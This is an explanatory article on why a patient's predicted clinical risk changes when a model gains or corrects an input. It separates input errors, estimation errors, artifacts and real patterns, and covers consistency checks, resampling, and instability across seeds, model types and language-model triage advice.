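# How to tell a model error from a real hidden pattern when a risk prediction changes

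## What is a risk prediction, and what can make it change?

A risk prediction model is a formula or algorithm that takes recorded facts about a person and returns the probability that an event will happen to them, usually within a set time. Researchers publish thousands of new models for medicine every year, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025). Doctors in British primary care widely use one called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Some models are regression equations with a weight for each input. Others are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, with too many parts for anyone to read. In either kind, a new fact about the patient can change the predicted risk, sometimes in a direction nobody expected.

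A hypothetical hospital patient with heart failure has a predicted 10% risk of dying during the stay. The doctor notices that the record leaves out the patient's complicated hypertension (high blood pressure that has already damaged organs such as the heart or kidneys) and enters it. The predicted risk drops to about 5%. The size of the drop comes from a real model. In *Data-driven reweighting of the Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices*, Kaier, Hazard and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of hospital death to 198,819 stays at a university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. They started from the 31 conditions of the Elixhauser index, a standard list of accompanying illnesses. In their model, complicated hypertension multiplies the odds of death by 0.48. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 10% means odds of 0.111. Multiplying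 by 0.48 gives odds of 0.053, or a risk of 5.1%. Obesity, depression, hypothyroidism and uncomplicated hypertension also lower the predicted risk, though by less.

Kaier and colleagues then converted these multipliers into whole-number points. Heart failure adds 2 points and complicated hypertension subtracts 2, so a patient with both has the same total as a patient with neither. They do not believe that hypertension protects anybody. They recommend using the index to adjust comparisons between groups of patients, and relying little on what any single condition contributes. A doctor who saw the score drop would still have to decide what the drop meant. This is about the easiest version of the problem, because the weights are public and are simply added together.

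### What the number means

A predicted risk describes a group. If a patient has a 30% risk of dying within five years, Riley and colleagues suggest that the doctor talk about 100 people with the same characteristics, of whom 70 are expected to be alive after five years and 30 to have died. Nobody knows which of these outcomes the patient will have.

"The same characteristics" here means the same recorded inputs and nothing else. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* works through a model with three yes/no inputs, which can sort patients into only 8 groups. Everyone in a group gets the same risk, however much they differ in ways for which the model has no input. A new input splits each group, and the patient lands in a smaller one where the event may be more or less common. (Whether some single true risk lies behind all these groupings is a separate question.)

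Thirty-one yes/no conditions allow more than two billion combinations, but the Freiburg data held fewer than 200,000 stays, so nobody could count the deaths for each combination. The model has to assume how the conditions combine. The Freiburg model assumes that each condition multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else the patient has, so it can return a risk even for combinations that few or no patients ever had. A risk prediction is therefore an estimate of how often the event occurs among people with the same recorded inputs, and in many cases nobody has observed that frequency directly.

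More flexible models allow interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, diabetes might raise the predicted risk from 10% to 15% for a 50-year-old but leave an 80-year-old's risk at 20%. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision support and the prediction of adverse events* contrasts such models with the early warning scores used on hospital wards, which add up a few variables so that anyone can see what each contributes. When people suspect that an algorithm has found a hidden pattern, they usually mean an interaction.

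The Freiburg index has no interactions, but its weight for complicated hypertension is still surprising. Each weight reflects what a condition adds once the other conditions are in the formula. Complicated hypertension and heart failure overlap so much that some diagnosis codes count as both in the American version of the index. The weight for heart failure may therefore already account for most of the risk, so that the weight for hypertension reflects only how these patients differ from other patients with heart failure. Kaier and colleagues similarly suggest that, among patients with other serious diagnoses, those with a hypertension code may be less severely ill.

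Researchers judge a model's predictions over many patients, mainly by calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event. Discrimination, usually measured by the AUC, is the chance that a person who has the event received a higher prediction than a person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.80 means that the model ranks 80 out of 100 such pairs correctly. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two British heart-risk models in 2 million patients. The models' AUCs were almost equal (0.771 and 0.776), but the second model overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared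 with 110 for the first.

Neither measure shows whether one patient's prediction is accurate. Researchers normally check calibration by pooling everyone with the same predicted risk, and those people can have very different inputs. If half of the people with a predicted risk of 10% belong to groups where the event occurs in 5%, and half to groups where it occurs in 15%, the model passes because the average is still 10%. Van Calster and colleagues call agreement between predicted and observed risk for every combination of inputs "strong calibration" and regard it as utopian. A model that does well on both measures can therefore be wrong about the combination that surprised the doctor.

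### Three changes that look alike on the screen

A shift is the difference between a person's predicted risk before and after a new input. At least three different events can produce a shift, and it looks the same on a screen whichever one caused it.

In the opening case, the same model received a value that had been missing. The weights, the patient and all the other entries stayed the same, and only the comparison group changed. However, many models cannot represent "unknown". A comorbidity index treats an illness missing from the record as one the patient doesn't have. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a user guide to the American version, *Elixhauser Comorbidity Software Refined for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses, v2025.1* (2024), which warns that a record may omit a condition because it did not affect the patient's treatment. So the first prediction of 10% described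 patients with heart failure and no code for hypertension, some of whom did have hypertension.

Alternatively, the developers may have retrained the model with an extra input. The patient and the facts already on record stay the same, but every weight in the formula can change, including those on inputs unrelated to the new one. A person's risk can then change even if their value for the new input is unremarkable. *Charlson comorbidity index has no incremental value for mortality risk prediction* reports a retraining of this kind for nursing home residents with COVID-19. Adding the Charlson index, a weighted sum of chronic conditions, changed the range of predicted risks from 13–64% to 11–66%, while the AUC stayed at 0.61. *Value of incorporating newly identified risk factors into risk prediction* reports adding further illnesses to a model for febrile neutropenia, a fever with a dangerously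 low white-cell count after chemotherapy. The AUC was 0.70 before and after, but among 5,030 patients the new version classified 171 better and 274 worse. Individual predictions can evidently change a fair amount even when overall accuracy, as measured by the AUC, does not.

The last possibility is that someone replaced an existing input value, while the model and its list of inputs stayed the same. If the new value corrects a mistake, the patient hasn't changed either, and the old prediction applied to a different kind of patient. If the new value is an update, such as this morning's blood pressure in place of last week's, the patient may well have changed in between, and each prediction may have been reasonable when it was made.

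### Four explanations for a shift

Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, describe a doctor whose software gives a high risk of sepsis for a patient who looks stable. They put the doctor's question as a choice: either the model has detected subtle changes in the vital signs that come before a collapse, or it has latched onto something that merely accompanied sepsis in the training data. Most people would frame it in roughly this way, as a hidden pattern or a mistake. But "mistake" covers several different things, which call for different checks, and a division into four works better:

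- An input error is a wrong, missing or miscoded value in a model that is otherwise sound. The doctor may have picked the wrong code, or opened the wrong patient's file.
- An estimation error is a learned relation that does not exist in the population. It comes from chance, too little data or arbitrary choices in training.
- An artifact is a relation that does exist in the data, but that treatment, measurement, selection or labelling produced, so that it misleads for the decision at hand.
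- A usable pattern is a relation that holds in new cases and stays valid for the decision that the prediction serves.

More than one can be at work in the same shift, as when a miscoded value meets a badly estimated weight.

Input errors are probably more common than users of these tools assume. *An interrater reliability analysis of preoperative mortality risk calculators* found only poor to moderate agreement between raters who used the same calculators on surgical patients. The German diagnosis codes also do not record whether a condition was present on admission or arose in the hospital, so the formula can count a complication of the stay as an earlier illness. AHRQ's software requires a marker showing whether the condition was present on admission for 18 of its 38 conditions.

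Estimation error grows as data become scarcer. Riley and colleagues ask how different a model would be if its developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, the established CRASH model gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval is wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics because the development data included few people like them.

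For complicated hypertension, estimation error is hard to rule out as the cause of the drop in the opening case. The code appeared in only 1.35% of the Freiburg stays, or roughly 2,700. The older weights in common use, which Kaier and colleagues print beside their own, give it 0, and AHRQ's published table (version 2022.1, since updated) gives it +1. The scales differ, but if the relation were a stable fact about patients, the sign should not depend on where the data came from. Chance doesn't explain the weights for obesity and depression, which are negative in all three sets. AHRQ estimated its weights, −7 for obesity and −9 for depression compared with +15 for heart failure, from about 18 million stays.

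That leaves an artifact or a usable pattern, and most of the evidence points to an artifact. Kaier and colleagues suggest that hospitals document these milder diagnoses more completely in planned, less urgent admissions, so the code may partly mark the kind of admission. They also note that records of emergency and short stays tend to be incomplete, so if a patient dies within hours, the early death would help to explain a missing code. Payment can also affect what gets coded. In *Comparison of Elixhauser and Charlson Methods for Discriminative Performance in Mortality Risk*, a study of Taiwanese patients with schizophrenic disorders, only 0.1% had an obesity code, because doctors got no extra pay for recording one. The study found no illness associated with lower mortality. Depression also has a weight of +2 in AHRQ's companion index for 30-day readmission, which would be odd if it made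 people more robust. AHRQ calls the negative weights "protective" only "in the context of the model".

The Freiburg weights still predicted hospital death better than the older weights when Kaier and colleagues tested them on 248,062 emergency heart-attack patients from across Germany. The AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.766. They tested all the weights together, so the gain doesn't show that any single weight is right, but the set clearly captures something that recurs in new patients.

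This is why "error or hidden pattern" is too coarse a choice. An artifact is a real pattern, and it can survive a test on fresh data. Watson, Krutzinna and colleagues, in *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms*, call it "spurious" that a well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, but those patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Whether a pattern is an artifact depends on how someone wants to use it. A researcher who compares death rates between hospitals may accept a code that marks planned admissions, since it helps to separate hospitals with easy cases from hospitals with hard ones. The same code is nearly useless to the doctor in the opening case, because typing "hypertension" into an emergency patient's record does not make the admission a planned one.

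The doctor can't settle the matter by waiting for the outcome either, because one patient's outcome is weak evidence. Survival had a probability of 90% under the first prediction and about 95% under the second, so it would favour the second by a factor of only 1.05. A death would favour the first by a factor of about 2. The difference would be clear among 1,000 such patients, with around 100 deaths expected under the first prediction and 51 under the second. But someone would have to find 1,000 patients with the same recorded inputs, and there may not be that many with an unusual combination.

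## Can the old and the new prediction both be right?

Both predictions can be right. In a small example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with identical records, and 200 of them go on to have a stroke. A model that uses only the record should give each patient a 20% risk. The hospital then tests all 1,000 for a new blood marker. The marker turns up in 250 patients, and 20 of them have a stroke (8%). Of the other 750, 180 have a stroke (24%).

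For a patient with the marker, the predicted stroke risk falls from 20% to 8%, and both figures are calibrated because each matches the stroke rate in its own group. The marker places her in a smaller group where strokes are rarer, whether or not it protects her from them.

A doctor who doubted this shift could easily check it by comparing the stroke rates of patients with and without the marker. But this comparison can be misleading when inputs interact.

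### Two inputs that matter only together

Suppose another 1,000 patients have a 20% risk, and there are two new inputs, A and B. Each is present in half the patients, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of the patients. The risk is 8% when A and B match (both present or both absent) and 32% when they differ. For example, if transplants between the sexes went wrong more often, A might mean that the transplant patient is female and B that the donor is female.

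| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 20 events in 250 (8%) | 80 events in 250 (32%) |
| A absent | 80 events in 250 (32%) | 20 events in 250 (8%) |

Among 500 patients with A, 100 have events, which is 20%. The numbers are the same for patients without A, with B, and without B. If the doctor enters A, the prediction stays at 20%. If she then enters B, it rises to 32% or falls to 8%. If she had entered B first, the whole shift would have come when she entered A, which makes it hard for any method to divide the shift between A and B.

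The effect of B is real, and a doctor who distrusts the shift can find it by comparing event rates with and without B only among patients with A. If she compares the rates among all patients instead, she will find 20% both times and may well conclude that the effect is a model error.

The exact cancellation is contrived. If B were present in 60% of patients instead of half, the risk would be 17.6% with A and 22.4% without it, so A alone would have some visible effect. Real interactions are probably more like this, but each input's separate effect can still be much smaller than their joint effect. Finding that the new input has little or no effect on its own is therefore poor evidence that the model made a mistake.

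### The averages have to agree

Although both predictions can be right, they can't be just any pair of numbers. The 1,000 patients in the marker example have 200 strokes however anyone divides them up. If a group has n people and d events, and a new input splits it into subgroups with n₁, n₂, ... people and d₁, d₂, ... events, then

d/n = (n₁/n)(d₁/n₁) + (n₂/n)(d₂/n₂) + ...

The left side is the correct old prediction, and the right side is the average of the correct new predictions, weighted by the size of each subgroup. This consistency condition requires the old prediction to equal the average of the new ones over people who looked alike before. In the marker example, 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 24% = 20%. In the interaction example, 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 32% = 20%.

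So if some people's risk falls, other people's risk has to rise. Risk falls by 12 points for each of the 250 patients with the marker and rises by 4 points for each of the other 750, so the average stays at 20%. But that average has to include everyone who looked alike. If doctors order the blood test only for patients who worry them, the tested patients' average risk may be well above 20% even if both predictions are right.

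The condition barely limits how a single patient's prediction can change, but it does limit how common large rises can be. At most a quarter of people at 20% can move to 80% or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 20%. Falls can be much more common. Up to 87% of people at 20% could move down to 8%, as long as the remaining 13% moved to nearly 100%. We can therefore learn very little from one patient's fall from 20% to 8%.

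The old and new predictions can both be right only if the new ones average out to the old one across many patients, and the Freiburg model's drop from 10% to 5.1% fails this test. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 heart failure patients with a predicted 10% risk of death and finds unrecorded complicated hypertension in 200 of them (an invented figure). Those 200 drop to 5.1%. The other 800 stay at 10%, because the model had already treated the blank entry as "no hypertension". The average falls to about 9%, but the group has only one death rate, so the old and new predictions can't both match it. To keep the average at 10%, the model would have to raise the risk slightly whenever a doctor confirmed that a patient did not have complicated hypertension, and it has no input for that.

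### How much movement to expect

A companion result about the size of the shifts uses p(1 − p) as a measure of uncertainty, where p is the predicted risk. This measure is zero when the risk is 0% or 100% and highest, at 0.25, when the risk is 50%. It also equals the average squared error of a calibrated prediction, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0.

Let p be the old prediction and q a person's new one, and suppose the consistency condition holds, so that q averages p among people who looked alike before. The squared movement is (q − p)² = q² − 2pq + p². Since q averages p, the middle term averages −2p², so the average squared movement is the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p(1 − p) before the update and q(1 − q) after it, so its average fall is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²). Since q averages p, this is also the average of q² minus p². The expected squared movement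 therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In the marker example, the average squared movement is 0.25 × 0.12² + 0.75 × 0.04² = 0.0048. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1552. In the interaction example, every prediction moves by 12 points, so the average squared movement is 0.12² = 0.0144. Uncertainty again falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.1456.

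The marker more than halves the predicted risk for a quarter of the patients, but it removes only 3% of the uncertainty (9% for A and B together). A large change in one person's predicted risk can come with a very modest gain in overall accuracy.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this equality into a statistical test of whether people revise their probabilities sensibly. Researchers can use it without knowing what information those people received. Someone is probably doing something wrong if they keep changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain, or if they become very certain with hardly any movement. For each revision, the test subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the squared change in probability, then checks whether the average difference is zero.

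In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin simplify the difference to (2p − 1)(p − q). For people who share one old prediction, the movement test is therefore the consistency condition in another form, because the result depends only on the gap between p and the average of q. If p is below 50%, new predictions that average too high give too much movement, and ones that average too low give too little. If p is exactly 50%, the result is zero whatever the new predictions are. Errors can also cancel in pooled data. Suppose the new predictions average 5 points too high both for people who started at 30% and for an equal number who started at 70%. The two groups contribute +0.02 and −0.02, so the pooled data pass the test. Comparing the averages directly at each level of old risk would reveal the problem, so it makes sense to do that first where the data allow it.

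The movement test needs a fair amount of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total squared movement of at least 3, which would take 625 patients at the rate in the marker example.

### What a failure or a pass means

If the averages differ by more than chance can explain, at least one set of predictions is miscalibrated for the people compared, because those people have a single event rate and two different averages can't both equal it. The test doesn't show which set is wrong.

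The answer is more complicated when the new prediction drops some of the old information. Augenblick and Rabin tested a website's algorithm that estimates the home team's chance of winning after each play of a baseball game. It seems to do this by looking up how often teams won from the same situation in the past. Across 11,753 games, its predictions moved about 7% less than the fall in uncertainty required, a small but statistically clear shortfall. One of several explanations they offer is that the algorithm discards information about earlier plays. Suppose that teams leading 2–0 always win, while teams leading 2–1 win 75% of the time. If a team leads 2–0 and then concedes a run, the prediction drops from 100% to 75%, although this team is still certain to win. The 75% is correct for teams leading 2–1 as a group, but wrong for those that had led 2–0.

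Medical predictions can have the same problem. If a retrained model keeps every old input and adds one, a failure means that one of the models gives the wrong frequency for its own inputs. But a failure could instead mean that the new prediction lost useful information if, for example, this morning's blood pressure replaced last week's.

Random error in the old predictions can also cause a failure. If the old predictions scatter around the correct values with a standard deviation of 5 points, and this scatter is unrelated to errors in the new predictions, it adds 0.005 to the difference, which is slightly more than all the movement in the marker example.

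A retrained model can pass this check without having found a real pattern, because the calculation uses only the predictions and can't distinguish a real marker from a random one. Suppose that the model gives 8% to 250 patients picked at random and 24% to the other 750, when the true rate is 20% in both groups. The new predictions still average 20%, and movement and the fall in p(1 − p) are both 0.0048, as in the marker example.

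The two models can also share a mistake. If the old model gives everyone 30% and the new one gives 12% to a quarter of them and 36% to the rest, both average 30%, even if the real event rate is 20%. Augenblick and Rabin found something similar in simulations. When simulated people started with a belief of 60% instead of the correct 50%, the test rejected about 5% or 6% of samples, roughly as many as it would reject by chance if nothing were wrong. Finding such errors requires comparing the predictions with outcomes.

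### A two-stage pneumonia model

In *Staged identification of CAP in fever patients across epidemic environments*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a pair of models that closely fits this situation. CAP is community-acquired pneumonia, which people catch outside hospital. The first model predicts it from seven facts that a patient can report before visiting a fever clinic, such as age, highest temperature and cough. The second uses the first model's prediction, age again and two ratios from a routine blood test.

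Because the old prediction is an input to the new model, the new predictions should average to the old one at every level. For example, among patients with an old prediction of 30%, the new predictions should average 30%. The two models should therefore have the same average prediction over all 1,781 patients in the training data, 362 of whom had pneumonia.

We can't run the movement test because the published figures don't include these averages or the squared shifts, but we can roughly calculate the change in the average. Gao and colleagues give typical predictions for three subgroups of the pneumonia patients. If these are means, they combine to about 40% under the first model and 56% under the second, a rise of about 16 points. They also report an "integrated discrimination improvement" of 0.26, which is usually defined as the average rise among people with the disease minus the average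 rise among people without it. Predictions for the 1,419 patients without pneumonia must therefore have fallen by about 10 points on average, and the average over everyone by about 5.

If both sets of predictions were calibrated, the average change between them would be zero, so at least one of the models seems to be miscalibrated on the data used to build it. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain a 5-point change. However, the published calibration curves for both models are fairly close to the ideal line, which is hard to reconcile with such a large change. The result therefore supports little more than comparing the two averages directly.

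Gao and colleagues also mention that the second model lowers most predictions. This isn't a failure in itself, because four out of five patients did not have pneumonia. One of the blood ratios could also raise a prediction by up to about 40 points, so many small decreases can balance a few large increases.

### Does a person have one true risk?

Like anyone, the patient belongs to many groups at once, and the event has a different frequency in each, so it isn't obvious whether her real risk is 20% or 8%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

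*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that a group matching a person on everything known about her is too small to learn from, so somebody has to choose what to leave out. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid considers whether the frequency in the matching group might settle down as more facts are added, so that the person would have a "deep" risk given all there is to know. He sees no clear reason why it should and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since the group shrinks until only the person is left. The idea may also defeat itself, because with complete information about a coin, the thumb and the air, the chance of heads might simply be 0 or 1. Dawid has some sympathy for the reply that nobody meant information that deep, and that the frequency might stabilise at a more ordinary level of detail. But he thinks this reply is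 vague even for coins and doesn't justify assuming a deep risk of dying within a year.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates a metaphysical problem (what the probability is) from an epistemological one (which probability should guide us). He thinks the metaphysical problem goes away once we accept that probability is a "two-place notion", always the probability of one thing given another. On this view, "What is her risk of stroke?" is incomplete, like "How far away is Paris?" The risk is 20% given her record and 8% given both her record and the marker. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

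Some numbers are still better than others. Dawid compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, while the other has a crystal ball and gives 0% or 100%, always correctly. Both are calibrated, because ordinary calibration doesn't depend on how much information a forecaster uses. Dawid then sets a stricter standard, which requires the forecasts to match the observed frequency in every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. He shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both meet this standard, their forecasts must converge in the long run. The individual risk is then essentially unique, but only relative to that information.

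If two models use exactly the same inputs and give a patient clearly different risks, at least one is wrong about people with her record, but models with different inputs may both be right. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, says it is well documented that valid medical models can give the same person very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the individuals in a population. For example, if the marker and inputs A and B were all available for the same 1,000 patients, a model using the marker could give one patient an 8% risk while a model using A and B gave her 32%. Both predictions would be calibrated, but they wouldn't determine what a model with all three inputs should give her.

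The doctor still has to choose which prediction to act on. If both are correct and the new one keeps all the old information, the new one is the better choice, because its average squared error is lower whenever the extra input changes anybody's predicted risk. But the new prediction is harder to get right, because each added input leaves fewer similar patients from whom to estimate the risk. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce this problem when a model makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

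## How far do predictions move when nothing real has been learned?

A new input can change a patient's predicted risk a great deal even if it is unrelated to the event being predicted. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients die and that a new blood marker is unrelated to death. If only 40 patients in the training data have the marker, on average 4 of them will die, but in about one sample in eight the number will be at most 1 or at least 8. A model that follows the data closely will then give patients with the marker a risk of 2.5% or less, or of 20% or more. A doctor who enters the marker will see the predicted risk drop by at least three quarters or at least double, even though she has learned nothing about the patient's real risk. If 4,000 training patients had the marker, their death rate would nearly always be between 9% and 11%.

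In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) measured how large this kind of estimation error can get. They simulated a population in which one input determined each person's risk and ten others were random noise. They drew 100 people, fitted a model, and repeated this 1,000 times. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 people per sample, predictions for someone with a true risk of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points.

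Riley and Collins found the same problem in GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack patients in which 2,851 of 40,830 died within 30 days. Nobody knows a real patient's true risk, so they refitted the model to resampled versions of the data and compared the results with the original predictions. The average difference was 0.27 percentage points with all the patients and 3 points with a random 300. In the smaller sample, someone with an original prediction of 50% could get anything from 10% to 80% from the refitted models.

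Software settings also affect the size of the difference. With 752 patients and the default settings, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) gave an average difference of 4.7 points. Limiting the trees to a depth of three reduced this to 1.9 points.

### Same data, different model

A neural network usually starts training with random weights and processes the patients in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, which has no medical meaning. Many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, so training on the same data with a different seed can produce a model that is about as accurate but behaves differently. This is an example of underspecification. When developers retrain a network with an extra input, they usually get a new random start as well, so some patients' risks would have changed even without the new input.

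Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the seed from the effect of the sample. They trained each of several models 100 times on simulated patients, drawing a new sample each time. They then repeated this with one fixed sample, changing only the seed. All the models classified between 72% and 74% of new patients correctly. The table gives the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 95% of predictions for patients with a true risk of 40–50%.

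| Model | New samples of 500 | New seeds, 500 patients | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random training | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Miller and Blume call the effects of the seed and of new samples comparable for neural networks. That seems too strong with 500 patients, where the seed produces only a little over a quarter of the spread that new samples produce. With 5,000 patients it produces more than half, because extra data reduce the effect of sampling much faster than the effect of the seed. The seed also affects less flexible models such as logistic regression, where the randomly trained version has a 10-point spread. Logistic regression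 normally has a single best set of weights, so this spread presumably comes from training that stops before reaching them.

A spread of this size matters most near a decision threshold. At a threshold of 53%, two versions of the larger network trained on different samples of 500 led to different decisions for the patients in the table about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for two versions with different seeds. But in the GUSTO-I data, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, who were mostly far enough above the 7% threshold that the decision stayed the same.

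Developers also have to choose a type of model. An older and much larger study, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020), compared 19 models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 3.6 million English patients. Nearly all the models used the same inputs as QRISK3, and their AUCs were all about 0.87. But for patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, one random forest predicted risks of 2.9–9.2% and one neural network predicted risks of 2.4–7.2%.

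Part of the disagreement arose because many patients left their practice before the ten years were up, and the commonly used machine learning models counted them as free of disease. Those models therefore underestimated risk. This explains why the ranges lie below 10%, but it explains less well why the top of the network's range is three times the bottom. When Li and colleagues removed the patients with incomplete follow-up, the predictions changed in size but varied as much as before.

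A newer study found similar disagreement between models with only six inputs. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models to detect deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) from the records of 6,087 patients. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, although the researchers measured them on the same patients they used to build the models. One patient's risk was 36% under logistic regression, 37% under a neural network and 3% under a random forest. The random forest was clearly miscalibrated, so the 3% is probably wrong. Another patient's risk was 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8% under the three models with the best AUCs. These differences are small, but only the 2.8% is above the usual threshold of 2%.

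The choice of variables can have as large an effect. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* describes successive versions of a QRISK-type model, fitted to the records of 3.8 million people. The versions differed in their risk factors, whether they allowed for regional differences and a trend over time, and how they filled in missing values. Women with a predicted risk of 9–10% in the first version had predicted risks of 4.4–16.3% in the last, while the equivalent of the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. The trend over time contributed most to the changes. The rate of disease fell by about 4% per calendar year, or roughly a third over ten years. That trend was real, so some of the movement reflected real information, but a patient's predicted risk still depended heavily on whether the developers included the trend.

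An unchanged AUC can't show whether such movement is real or arbitrary, because a real risk factor and a new seed can both reshuffle people without changing the AUC much. Stern (2022), in *Why Risk Factors Minimally Change the ROC Curve AUC*, considers what happens when a standard cardiovascular model gains a real, fully independent risk factor that doubles risk. Every group of people with the same old risk splits into a higher and a lower group. But people from neighbouring groups move into the gap, so the overall distribution of risks, on which the AUC depends, barely widens.

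### Blank entries and rare combinations

A prediction can also depend on a value that nobody measured. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 65% of patients had no cholesterol ratio on record and 40% had no body mass index. Many models can't run with a blank, so the software has to fill in a value. Suppose each extra point of the cholesterol ratio multiplies the odds of heart disease by 1.2. If a patient's predicted risk is 10% when the software fills in a ratio of 4, it is 11.8% when the software fills in 5. Changing the default would therefore change her predicted risk without any new measurement. When a doctor later enters her measured ratio, the prediction changes both because the model has new information and because it no longer uses a guess.

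Li and colleagues filled in each missing measurement ten times with different plausible values and averaged the predictions. This makes the result less dependent on any one guess, but it can't replace the actual measurement.

The training data may include no patients with a rare combination of inputs. Suppose the risk is 5% for people with neither of two conditions, 10% for people with only A, and 20% for people with only B, and nobody in the data has both. For a person with both conditions, a model that multiplies odds gives a risk of about 35%, while a model that adds risks gives 25%. A decision tree that splits on B first gives 20%, because none of the patients with B also have A, so it can't learn the effect of A on them. All three models fit the data perfectly, and a test on similar patients couldn't distinguish them. If a doctor adds A to the record of a patient with B, the predicted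 risk rises by 15 points, 5 points or not at all, depending only on the type of model.

### Inputs that should carry no information

Noise can also make predictions less stable. Riley and Collins took 752 GUSTO-I patients, of whom 53 had died, and added 20 columns of random numbers to the seven real inputs. They fitted the model with the LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights and drops inputs that seem useless. The average difference between original and refitted predictions was 1.9 percentage points without the noise columns and 2.9 with them. Patients with an original risk of 30% could get predictions from about 10% to 60% from refitted models. Different refits kept different noise columns and sometimes dropped real inputs, so the LASSO didn't reliably filter out the noise.

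Language models can respond to many more irrelevant details because their input is free text. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took patient messages and changed details that should not affect treatment. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the letter case, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. Then they asked four language models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive resources such as a test or referral.

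Advice on managing at home changed most, with reported shift rates of 12.9% for colourful language, 7.0% for typos and 6.4% for extra spaces. Advice on visits and resources was steadier. Extra spaces shifted it at rates of 0.9% for visits and 0.3% for resources. The results for spaces and typos are the most convincing, because simple text-editing rules made those changes. A language model rewrote the messages to make them more colourful or hesitant, and may have slightly altered their medical content. A patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain is also arguably giving the doctor different information.

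Language models typically choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same message differently each time. A repeat of this kind of test should therefore start by submitting the unaltered message several times to measure how often the answer changes without an edit. Only changes beyond that rate are due to the edit. The models in the study included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Later work includes *CLEAR* (2026), on noise and ambiguity in medical text, and *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), on how patients frame their questions.

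People may be sensitive to such details as well. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 36 medical students and concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more. Conversations and summaries generated by a language model affected the students more. The conclusion about gender and style is weaker than it looks because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that always gives the same answer has zero mutual information, as does one that answers at random. The models in this study almost never recommended that patients manage at home, so they could score badly on that question without changing their advice much.

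### Refitting on resampled data

Developers can check whether a shift is larger than the movement that sampling and seeds produce:

1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Rebuild the old and the new model on this set with a fresh seed. Repeat every step of the original procedure, including any selection of inputs and settings.
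3. Calculate the patient's risk under both models and subtract the old risk from the new one.
4. Repeat all this at least 200 times and find the range that holds the middle 95% of the shifts.

Riley and Collins recommend this procedure for examining one model's predictions. To apply it to a shift between two models, developers can subtract one model's prediction from the other's. If the shift came from entering a missing value into an unchanged model, they can rebuild that one model and calculate the risk with and without the value.

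Suppose the patient's risk fell from 20% to 12%. If the middle 95% of the refitted shifts run from −11 to −4 points, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample or the seed. If they run from −17 to +5, the data don't show whether the risk should rise or fall. The pattern could still be real in that case, because a true effect that applies to only a few training patients will also look unstable.

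Both models should use the same resampled patients because their errors tend to be correlated. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 3 points and the correlation between them is 0.8, the shift has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Treating the two predictions as independent would give 4.2 points and could hide a stable shift.

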